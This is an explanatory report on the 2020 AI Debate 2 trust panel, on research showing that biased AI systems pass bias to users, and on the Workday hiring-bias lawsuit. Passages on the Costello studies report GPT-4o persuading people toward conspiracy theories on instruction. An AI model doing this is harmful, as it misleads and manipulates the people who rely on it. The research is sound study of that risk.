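# The "Towards AI We Can Trust" panel at AI Debate 2 (December 2020)

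## The panel, its speakers and the surviving record

The organisation Montreal.AI streamed AI Debate 2, an online event about the future of artificial intelligence, on Wednesday 23 December 2020, from 4 to 7 pm Eastern time. The sixteen speakers were divided into three panels. The last panel, "Towards AI We Can Trust", had four members: Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google; Celeste Kidd, a psychologist; Ryan Calo, a law professor; and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM. They were there to discuss what would make AI systems worth trusting, whereas most of the evening concerned how to make the systems more capable.

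Vincent Boucher, the president of Montreal.AI, organised the event with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who moderated. Exactly a year earlier, Marcus had debated the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on whether deep learning could by itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Marcus opened the second event with a broader question, "how can we take AI to the next level?", according to Yuan Yuan's report for the technology news site Synced.

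Marcus also gave audience figures, preserved in the Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2*, a partial repost of the news site ZDNet's report. About 3,500 people had registered in advance, and 348 were watching on Facebook at the start. The 2019 debate had reached 30,000 by the end of the night, but comparing that total with the 348 reveals little about whether interest had fallen, because the 348 covers only one platform in the opening minutes.

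Each speaker had about three minutes. Judea Pearl, the Turing Award winner known for the mathematics of cause and effect, evidently wanted more time, as he posted on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) the talk he would have given in six minutes. Discussion followed the talks, and viewers could send in questions. Choe, in *AI debate 2* (2020), thought the first panel had missed the point of a good question from a viewer about how a system should deal with concepts it has never encountered.

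AI Debate 2 was a series of panels rather than a formal debate. *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), a blog post by gigasquid, who watched live, describes it as "more of a showcase of ideas". The panels ran one after another, and the programme set none of them against the others, so any conflict between making AI more capable and making it trustworthy has to be inferred from what the speakers argued. The clearest disagreement that gigasquid reports spanned two panels. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, on the second panel, objected to how AI researchers were using his distinction between fast and slow thinking, on which Rossi had based her own proposal.

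### The four speakers

The speakers' posts below come from Futurium's announcement of the event, *Moving AI Forward* (2020), and the talk titles come from Montreal.AI's page, *AI Debate 2* (2020).

| Speaker | Post in December 2020 | Title of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Calo | Associate professor of law, University of Washington; co-director of its Tech Policy Lab | Artificial Intelligence Policy: Not Just A Matter of Principles |
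| Celeste Kidd | Professor, University of California, Berkeley; head of the Kidd Lab | Profound impacts of AI (and its biases) on human beliefs |
| Margaret Mitchell | Senior research scientist, Google | Ethics in the Vision and Language of Artificial Intelligence |
| Francesca Rossi | IBM Fellow and AI Ethics Global Leader | Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: Towards more general and trustworthy AI |

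Two of the four speakers worked for companies that build AI, and two for universities. Rossi was also president-elect of the AAAI, the field's main scholarly society, and sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a body in which companies and other organisations discuss responsible practice. Kidd was also known outside psychology as one of the "Silence Breakers", whom *Time* magazine named Person of the Year in 2017 for speaking out about sexual harassment.

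Of the four titles, only Rossi's includes a goal for AI research itself, "more general" AI. That goal puts her closest to the speakers who opened the evening.

### What the first panel wanted from AI

Speakers on the first panel, "Architecture and Challenges", proposed goals that were mostly things an AI system should be able to do. This fits one part of the capability-first view, that the main task of AI research is to make systems more able. The press reports don't show any of the speakers defending the other part, that social effects can be handled later or by other people.

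Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University had created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped set off the deep learning boom. She asked what the field's next "north star" should be, after object recognition had long served as one. She drew her answer from evolution, arguing that animals became intelligent by sensing the world and moving about in it, while AI systems learned from data that people had gathered and labelled. Li wanted agents that perceive, act and learn from the results, and she was building such agents in her laboratory, as Ben Dickson reported for VentureBeat.

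Richard Sutton, of DeepMind and the University of Alberta, thought the field was arguing about methods without first agreeing on an account of what an intelligent system is trying to do and why. The neuroscientist David Marr had called such an account a computational theory. Sutton proposed reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. The agent has to work out a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a value function (an estimate of how much reward lies ahead) and a generative model (a way of predicting how the world will respond). The goal, in Sutton's words, is "to maximize an arbitrary reward signal". Because the reward is arbitrary, the theory covers how to pursue it but leaves open which reward to choose and whose interests it should serve.

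Ken Stanley, a research manager at OpenAI, began by observing that computers solve problems people set, whereas people keep inventing things that solve no existing problem. He called this open-ended innovation. According to Synced, he listed aspects of intelligence that researchers neglect, including divergence, preserving diversity and collecting "stepping stones", results that later prove useful for purposes nobody had in mind. Evolution does all of this, but nobody had yet reproduced it in an algorithm.

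Yejin Choi of the University of Washington made the sharpest criticism of existing systems. She said deep learning can "solve a dataset without solving the underlying task" because the systems lack common sense about the world. She doubted that bigger successors to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would fix this, and compared the hope to "making the tallest building in the world taller". Choi suggested combining neural networks with symbolic representations, bringing knowledge into reasoning, and building tests that require more than sorting things into categories.

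"Capability-first" could thus have meant at least four different research programmes that evening, and Choi was partly complaining that the systems were unreliable. Luis Lamb, a Brazilian computer scientist on the same panel, asked for machine learning that people could trust, explain and interpret. The first and third panels therefore overlapped more than the event's programme suggests. Lamb treated trust as a property to engineer into a system. Mitchell and Kidd thought it also depended on who builds the system and what happens to the people who use it, and both had a recent case in mind.

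### Three weeks after Gebru left Google

In early December 2020 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper. She and Mitchell had led the company's Ethical AI team together, though Gebru recalled in the Ford Foundation's *On What Matters* (2023) that Mitchell "had actually started the team". They had written the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with the linguist Emily Bender and others. It warned about the energy and money needed for ever larger language models, which learn to predict text, about the prejudices in the huge, uncurated collections of text they learn from, and about readers' tendency to find meaning in fluent output.

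Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had raised the objections, and wrote that otherwise she would work out a date for leaving. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored too much relevant work to meet the company's standard, and that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Both sides agree that she had made staying conditional and that Google ended her employment at once instead of negotiating, but they disagree on whether her conditional threat to leave was a resignation.

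Accounts also differ on why Gebru left Google. According to a summary of a later event, NYU McSilver Institute's *In Conversation with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Minerva Tantoco on Ethical AI*, Google fired her for raising discrimination in the workplace. The summary does not mention the paper. The two explanations are compatible, since Gebru had written to colleagues that same week criticising how the company treated women and minorities. Kahn reported in *A.I. needs to get real* (2020) that by the middle of the month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was trying to reassure employees that the company remained committed to diversity.

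Kidd addressed the matter at the panel, saying it was "a terrifying time for ethics in AI". She concluded that private interests will not support diversity, equity and inclusion, and that a "homogeneous narrow-minded minority" controls the algorithms that run much of people's lives. These are broad conclusions to draw from one departure from one company, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which is separate from Montreal.AI, also saw wider effects. It wrote that the firing had chilled hopes of collaboration between universities and industry.

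Mitchell was still a Google employee and was a co-author of the disputed paper. She used her three minutes to present work that she and Gebru had been doing together. Synced quotes her as saying that "one of the key things we were really trying to push forward" was foresight, the attempt to think about a system's effects at every stage of building it. Google dismissed Mitchell as well in February 2021, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents out of its systems. Press reports at the time said she had been searching her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The Ethical AI team had lost both its leaders within three months. Mitchell's dismissal was a second case supporting Kidd's claim, though it came from the same company and the same dispute.

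### What survives of the evening

The best record of the talks is on video. Montreal.AI's page links a separate recording for each of the sixteen speakers except Stanley, for whom it links slides instead. It links no transcript. The organisers' page for the 2019 debate, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, links a transcript, both speakers' slides and a series of written replies that Marcus and Bengio exchanged afterwards. Some of the 2020 speakers added their own texts. Pearl supplied his six-minute script, and Lamb supplied some closing reflections and a reading list. The page has only video for the four members of the trust panel.

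The written reports cover the panel unevenly. Synced quotes Kidd and Mitchell at some length but does not mention Calo or Rossi. VentureBeat's article of 2 January 2021, which is about routes to more capable AI, omits the panel entirely. The Dukakis Institute's repost of Tiernan Ray's ZDNet report stops after the first three speakers, Li, Pearl and Robert Ness. The two bloggers also focused on other things. Choe picked out Li and Stanley, and gigasquid mentions Rossi only as a co-author of a paper on fast and slow thinking. The sources also differ on the length of the event, which Synced gives as four hours and gigasquid and the programme give as three.

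None of these accounts quotes a sentence from Calo or Rossi. The closest written evidence is the list of readings that the speakers recommended to the audience beforehand, which Boucher collected in *AI Debate 2* (2020). Calo chose his own *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017), whose title overlaps with that of his talk. Rossi chose *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, which she wrote with Grady Booch and others in autumn 2020. These papers are good guides to what Calo and Rossi thought, but weaker evidence of what they said in their three minutes. The list is not much help for Kidd, whose entry is a review of research on curiosity. Mitchell's entry is a recorded talk from earlier in 2020, *Intentional ignorance is a value-laden choice*.

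### The closing question, and the debate of 2022

For his last question, Marcus asked everyone where they wanted AI to go. The blogger gigasquid paraphrased ten of the answers without naming the speakers. Several are about science, such as understanding the brain or the varieties of intelligence. Others are close to the trust panel's concerns. One speaker wanted AI to help people see their own biases, another wanted its costs and benefits spread around the world, and a third hoped that deciding which values to give machines would make people clearer about their own. Nothing in the post supports attributing the first of these three answers to Kidd or Mitchell, or the third to Rossi.

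Marcus summed up by adapting a proverb, "It takes a village to raise an AI that's ethical, robust, and trustworthy". He added that he saw much convergence among the speakers, and Lamb also described convergence in his closing reflections. They may have been right, but the format would have made it hard for the speakers to show how far they disagreed. Each of the sixteen had three minutes, and the panels did not have to respond to one another.

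The next debate in the series, on 23 December 2022, left more room for disagreement. Its subject was AGI, and matters that had shared a single panel in 2020 were now split between two of its five panels, "Ethics and morality" and "AI: Policy and Net Contribution". Rossi was the only one of the four trust panellists to return. This time there is a long written account, Ray's ZDNet report *Machines that think like humans*, which describes her openly disagreeing with Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, over whether to program explicit values into machines. Clune opposed it. He argued that systems that learn would outperform anything coded by hand, that society would adopt the most powerful ones, and that nobody knows how to write ethics down as a program. He preferred to train systems on human feedback, with an endless supply of examples and hard cases. Rossi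 thought that data alone would not yield values and that rules were needed too. She granted that it might be impossible to hard-code values, but held that people outside the system must at some point be able to see what they are.

Marcus wrote in *An epic AI Debate* (2022) that Rossi doubted current approaches could produce systems that behave ethically enough, and wanted humans kept in the loop. He closed that evening by returning to his remark about the village, which he called "even more true now". He said AI had been a child in 2020 and had since become "a rambunctious teenager".

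## How bias enters AI systems and reaches human beliefs

In separate talks, Mitchell argued that people's biases enter an AI system at every stage of development, and Kidd argued that the system then passes these biases to its users, perhaps permanently. If both are right, developers can't safely wait until systems are more capable to address their social effects, because by then the biases will be in the users as well as the software.

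### Choices at every stage

Mitchell said that no algorithm is neutral and no programming is apolitical. According to Synced, she said human biases and value judgements are present in the training data, the structure of the system, the post-processing of its results and the final output.

A system for sorting job applications involves choices at all four stages. Someone must decide which past applications the model will learn from, and whether a "successful" applicant is one who got the job or one who did it well. Engineers choose which facts about an applicant the model can use, and whether rejecting a good applicant counts as a worse mistake than accepting a bad one. Someone then sets a cut-off for the model's results. The output can be a number, a ranked list or a paragraph of reasons, and recruiters may not trust these formats equally.

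If "neutral" means free of value judgements, Mitchell's claim is almost true by definition, since nobody can build a system without choosing what it is for. But this doesn't mean every system is badly biased.

Mitchell used the phrase "bias laundering" for human bias that passes through a technical system and comes out looking neutral. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 300 qualified people in each. Its managers hire only qualified people, but they hire 150 of the 300 in the first group (50%) and 75 of the 300 in the second (25%). The company then trains a model to predict whether the managers would hire someone. If the model learns the pattern correctly, it gives qualified applicants a score of 0.50 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, and the company calls this score "suitability".

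The model predicts the managers' past decisions accurately, so it will do well when tested against them. It is a poor measure of who can do the job, but the company can't find the mistake in its records because it never saw how the 150 and 225 qualified people it turned away would have performed. Deleting the group from the data may not help if an applicant's school or postcode reveals it. Before the company used the model, an applicant could have asked the managers to explain their preference, but now the managers can point to a score.

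A cutoff can also widen the gap. If the company interviews only applicants who score above 0.40, all 300 qualified people from the first group get an interview and none of the 300 from the second do. Real scores would be more spread out, so the result would be less extreme, but a two-to-one preference can still become much stronger without anyone choosing that.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that produced this kind of growth. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why, the researchers retrained the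 network on other sets of answers, or labels. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers differed from the true 50%.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's own answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
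| Random answers, tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same small bias did far more damage when the labels were noisy. In the last row, the pictures did not help predict the label, so the best strategy was to always guess the more common answer.

### Foresight and diverse teams

Mitchell's first remedy was foresight. One tool for this is the model card, which Mitchell, Gebru and others had proposed in 2019. This short document describes a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups of people. The face experiment gives some support to foresight, since a developer who checked the labels' quality before training could have avoided most of the amplification.

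*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model told to argue either for or against it. When OpenAI's standard GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

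Developers can evidently reduce a harm once they know what to look for. This is weaker evidence that they can foresee harms, because the researchers had picked this one in advance. Despite OpenAI's extensive safeguards, GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

The second remedy was to have "a diversity of perspectives and background at the table" from the start. Synced reports no evidence from Mitchell that this works. The closest thing to a direct test is *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by the economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues. The researchers gave about 400 AI engineers varying training data, incentives and advice, and each engineer built a model to predict people's performance in mathematics. Better data reduced bias the most. Women and engineers from minorities did not write less biased code than others. But engineers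 from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

This supports mixed teams, but not the idea that some kinds of people are less biased programmers. Cowgill and colleagues also set the task themselves, so they couldn't test whether a more varied team would choose different problems or notice sooner who might be harmed.

### Kidd's account of how beliefs form

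In December 2019, a year before the panel, Kidd told thousands of researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that "there's no such thing as a neutral platform" and that the algorithms promoting online content have profound effects on what people believe. *The AI Community Needs to Take Responsibility for its Technology*, a forum post, reproduces both remarks from a press report. At the panel, she added that biased AI systems strengthen their users' own biases.

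The stronger claim, that the effects are "likely irreparable", comes from Synced's paraphrase, and Kidd may not have used the word "irreparable". She and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane were more cautious in their 2023 *Science* article, *How AI can distort human beliefs*, where they wrote that false information and bias are "not easily correctable after the fact".

In Kidd's theory, people are curious and look for information when they are uncertain, which is also when they are most open to changing their minds. Once they have an answer, they become less uncertain and less curious, and they give later evidence less weight. They can feel certain even when they are wrong. In a 2018 experiment on learning new concepts, Kidd and three colleagues found that people's certainty depended mainly on how well their previous guesses had turned out.

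Kidd and Birhane thought generative AI, which produces text and images on request, was well suited to exploiting this. People consult it when they are unsure, and they learn more readily from sources that seem confident and knowledgeable. The systems answer fluently, without the pauses and phrases like "I think" that signal doubt. Repetition makes false statements more believable, even to people who once knew they were false. Users can then pass the belief on to each other, and AI output on the web becomes training data for later models.

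An example with invented numbers, using Bayesian statistics (the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence), shows how much of this would happen to a perfectly rational learner. Someone with no idea whether a claim is true starts with an even prior, written Beta(1, 1). Each piece of evidence for the claim adds one to the first number, and each piece against it adds one to the second. The strength of belief is the first number divided by the sum of both, so it starts at 0.5. The person then gets ten answers from an AI system, eight for the claim and two against, which gives Beta(9, 3) and raises belief to 9/12, or 0.75. Two facts against the claim then give Beta(9, 5) and lower belief only to 9/14, or about 0.64. Meeting those two facts first would have given Beta(1, 3) and lowered belief from 0.5 to 0.25.

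The two facts have less effect the second time because there is more evidence for them to outweigh. With all twelve pieces of evidence, though, belief is 0.64 regardless of the order. Six contrary facts instead of two would have brought it back to 0.5, so ordinary learning can make a belief hard to correct, but not impossible.

In Kidd's theory, people who feel certain also stop looking, so they may never take in the contrary facts. They may also count ten answers from one system as ten independent pieces of evidence. If the ten answers should count as only one piece of evidence in favour, belief should rise only to 0.67, and the two contrary facts should then lower it to 0.40.

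### Do users become more biased?

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether their biased network would affect people. Fifty new participants judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The important measure was the first judgement, before the network's answer appeared. Participants initially called 49.9% of the sets sad. This rose to an average of 56.3% over the 300 trials with the network, and to 61.4% in the last block. The effect size was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology.

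Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant increase. When another group saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person, the share reached 55.3% in the last block. Some of the influence therefore came from people's view of AI, as Kidd's theory predicts, and some from the network's more strongly biased answers.

Judging that a face looks sad is very different from holding a social stereotype, so the researchers also tested a stereotype using Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Of the pictures it generated of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly looked at six faces, varying in race and sex, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract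 patterns instead showed no such change.

Kidd and Birhane worried that a judge who had used a biased risk score would keep its bias after the court stopped using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested the same possibility with medical diagnosis. Their participants decided whether a patient had an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in a sample of cells. A simulated AI gave good advice except on one type of sample, where it was always wrong. In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, those with the AI's help got 35% of these samples wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still got 18% wrong. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the corresponding error rate fell only from 37% to 33%, although four in five participants said they had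 noticed mistakes in the advice.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test with 243 people, some of whom never had the AI's help. With the AI off, the error rate was 24% among people who had used it without a warning, 15% among those warned that AI can be biased and make mistakes, and 6% among those who had never used it. The gap between 24% and 6% replicates the inherited bias. The benefit of the warning is less certain, since the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

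At the University of Aberdeen, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) studied gender stereotypes in four experiments with 782 people, the second a replication of the first, reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Participants chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that went against the stereotypes eliminated the original bias and even reversed it, though its influence was weaker than that of stereotyped advice. The hiring experiments summarised in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) come closest to the invented company. In them, people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

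Kidd was right that biased systems can strengthen bias in their users. Several teams have found this effect with different tasks, and the replications have held up. The experiments are a weaker guide to the size of the effect in ordinary life, because most used artificial tasks and single sessions. The same process can also make people's own judgements more accurate, as Glickman and Sharot found when people worked with an accurate algorithm.

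### Can people recover?

None of those experiments tested whether the bias is permanent. Vicente and Matute switched the AI off within the same session, and Glickman and Sharot left how long the effect lasts to later research. Research on persuasion provides better evidence on this question.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's existing belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. These beliefs were often long-standing and would be expected to resist correction.

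The newer experiments by Costello and colleagues test Kidd's theory more closely, because the participants started out unsure and the AI resolved their uncertainty in the wrong direction. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

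That is hard to reconcile with "irreparable". But the correction was immediate and thorough, and someone misled by a chatbot at home usually won't get one like it. They might not look for one either, since participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the AI that debunked them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the one that promoted them.

Corrections can also be weaker than in the 2024 study. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested them within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. In experiments with 472 and 1,042 participants, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. One to two months later, people who had received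 the correction after the Trump shooting were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life, but the correction after Kirk's death had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

Changes in political opinion fade too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive standard model moved opinion by almost 12 percentage points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The rest had faded without any organised correction, but that is still a large lasting effect from one conversation with a system that people use every day. The study is also relevant to Mitchell's point about development choices, because the training and prompting methods that made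 models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

On this evidence, "irreparable" is too strong, but "not easily correctable" is about right for beliefs that nobody tries to correct. A stereotype may be harder to change than a conspiracy theory because it can form without any false statement that a later conversation could rebut, for example when someone scrolls past hundreds of pictures of white male managers. Allan and colleagues' result suggests that contrary examples would help, but they measured only the immediate effect.

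The evidence is thinnest for the cases that worried Kidd most. On beliefs spreading through whole populations, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites only preliminary results, which point to less polarisation in mixed networks of people and AI. On long-term use, Dohnány et al. have proposed that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's beliefs over extended conversations, enough to contribute to psychiatric illness. A study with a single session and a careful debriefing can't rule that out. Kidd and Birhane also made research on children a high priority, because children have less settled beliefs and are quicker to treat technology as human. The experiments on correction, however, all used adults.

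## Calo's case that ethical principles are not enough

Mitchell's remedies, foresight and mixed teams, work only in companies that choose to adopt them. Calo's title described AI policy as "Not Just A Matter of Principles". Without a transcript of the talk, this section takes his argument from the essay he recommended beforehand, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). The essay surveys the questions AI raises for lawmakers and newcomers to the subject, and leaves most of them open. But it does argue that ethics can't replace policy, by which Calo meant official planning and decisions in the public interest.

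### Why principles fall short

People disagree about ethics. Immanuel Kant judged actions by duty and Jeremy Bentham by the happiness they produce, and both, in Calo's words, "get to say 'should'". An official decision at least settles what people must do for now. Ethics also has no hard enforcement, so even if everyone agreed on a principle, nobody could fine a company for dropping it.

Calo therefore expected the leading AI companies to prefer ethical standards to binding rules, because they could change or ignore the standards without penalty. As few as seven companies, including Google, IBM and Baidu, seemed to be far ahead of everyone else in AI. Google's later break with both leaders of its Ethical AI team fits his prediction. Companies can also have better motives, and Calo thought the people he had met through the Partnership on AI were sincere. But his argument doesn't depend on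 bad faith, because a company can easily drop even a sincere promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Calo's last point is that the US government has often attacked industries' codes of ethics as restraints of trade, or agreements that stop competitors from competing. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding by forbidding engineers to discuss price until a client had chosen one of them. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Justice Department sued, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, refusing to accept that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. Calo also lists cases against structural engineers, chiropractors and doctors.

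The engineers' rule certainly protected their fees and may also have protected the public, so Calo wanted people to look at who writes a code and how it affects the market. The case also creates a problem for binding codes. If the leading AI developers agreed to hold back any model that failed certain tests, they would risk violating antitrust law, because they would be competitors jointly withholding a product. A legislature could impose the same tests without that risk. The point is limited, because one company's pledge is not an agreement with its rivals, and engineers and doctors still have codes of ethics after losing particular rules.

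### Policy without a general AI law

Calo also rejected "governance", then a popular word for this work. He found it unclear who was governing what, and he noted that much of the academic literature on governance assumes that authority will or should move away from the state. Private bodies run parts of the internet, for example, including its address system. But a few companies dominate AI, and he thought using the word there implicitly assigned them responsibility that belongs to government.

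"Policy" allows for new laws without requiring them. In 2017 Calo doubted that general laws about AI were wise or even feasible yet, but he thought governments should already be building expertise, studying AI's effects and making smaller changes to existing law. They could also set conditions on the AI they buy, as when a city buying software to score defendants writes a right to outside testing into the contract. He made a similar point to Stanford CIS in *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, saying there was "no possible way to have some omnibus AI law" and that lawmakers should look for assumptions in existing law that no longer hold because of AI.

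This puts him closer to the opponents of early regulation than his title suggests. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a US think tank that favours free markets, warns that premature regulation would probably harm innovation and that governments shouldn't punish large firms for leading. Calo could accept the warning about timing, but he would not accept that companies should set the rules in the meantime.

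### Decisions about people's lives

The essay separates two problems that are both called algorithmic bias. Calo uses the term "inequality in application" for products that work worse for some people. His examples include a camera that warned a Taiwanese-American blogger that she was blinking and a translation engine that turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". He also applies the term to tools that people in power use only on others. Police forces, for instance, use software to predict where crimes will happen but don't routinely use it to predict which officers will use excessive force.

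"Consequential decision-making" is Calo's term for systems that help decide matters such as who gets parole. Better data may be all that the camera needs. A person facing prison, however, has a right to a certain kind of process, and an accurate prediction doesn't supply it. Calo therefore wanted policymakers to answer three questions:

- What are the existing procedures for? Their aims can conflict, as when the US Constitution demands a criminal trial that is both careful and quick.
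- Which of those aims can a machine serve? Deep learning may predict what will happen without giving a reason, and mercy may be impossible to automate.
- How should people design and check the systems in practice? Calo thought that experts had neglected efficiency, since a perfect process that reaches only a handful of people a year is no use to the rest.

Accuracy matters as well. Setting prison sentences by rolling a die would be transparent and would treat every group alike, but nobody would call it fair. Researchers had found that making a system less biased or more transparent can make it less accurate. Calo therefore wanted society either to find designs that avoid this conflict or to choose a trade-off it could defend.

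None of this is possible unless outsiders can examine the system, and companies have little reason to let them. Calo reports calls to remove three legal hurdles. Trade secret law can let a company hide how its software works from a defendant who wants to challenge a risk score. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, can deter researchers who would have to break a website's terms of use to test it, perhaps by creating false profiles. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Removing these hurdles would make harm easier to prove, though it wouldn't make anyone liable for it.

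### Who answers when software rejects an applicant?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which sells recruitment systems to employers, and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes also cover an employer's "agent", and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the job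 of rejecting applicants to Workday. Lin held that this could make Workday an agent even though software did the rejecting.

Lin had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the law doesn't reach the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Workday wanted to leave any such gap to the legislature, but Lin answered that Congress had already filled it with the word "agent". Her ruling is good evidence for Calo's view that policy doesn't have to mean new law.

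In the same ruling, Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. The remaining claim is disparate impact, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Under this theory, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

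Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. He needed only plausible allegations at that stage, and the order only meant that people would be notified of the case. More than 15,000 joined. In March 2026, Lin held that the age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive, 2026). In June she ruled that Workday could face claims under California law from applicants elsewhere, because it allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) adds that she also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

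The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that employers decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs describe being rejected or ignored in the same way by the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not.

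That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would get rejection or silence from both groups of employers even if the feature did discriminate. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Mobley's own record also proves little. Someone with a 2% chance at each job would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time (0.98^100), assuming independent decisions.

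Rates for whole groups would be more informative. In an invented example, employers using a feature interview 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones. If similar employers without the feature show the same rates, it probably isn't the cause. If those employers interview 30% and 27%, the feature may well be the cause. But Workday says that the data handed over in the case contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. Calo's three reforms wouldn't remove this obstacle for the plaintiffs, because opening a company's records doesn't help if the records lack the necessary facts.

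Government support has also proved less final than Calo's account of policy implies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley in 2024 and cited its own guidance on hiring software. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact. The guidance was gone by that May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mobley's suit continued because the statutes let private people sue.

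Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess only qualifications. The hearing on both of its November requests is set for 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. Workday has had to defend itself in court but has not yet had to pay or change anything, and no court has decided whether its software discriminates.

### Binding rules in December 2026

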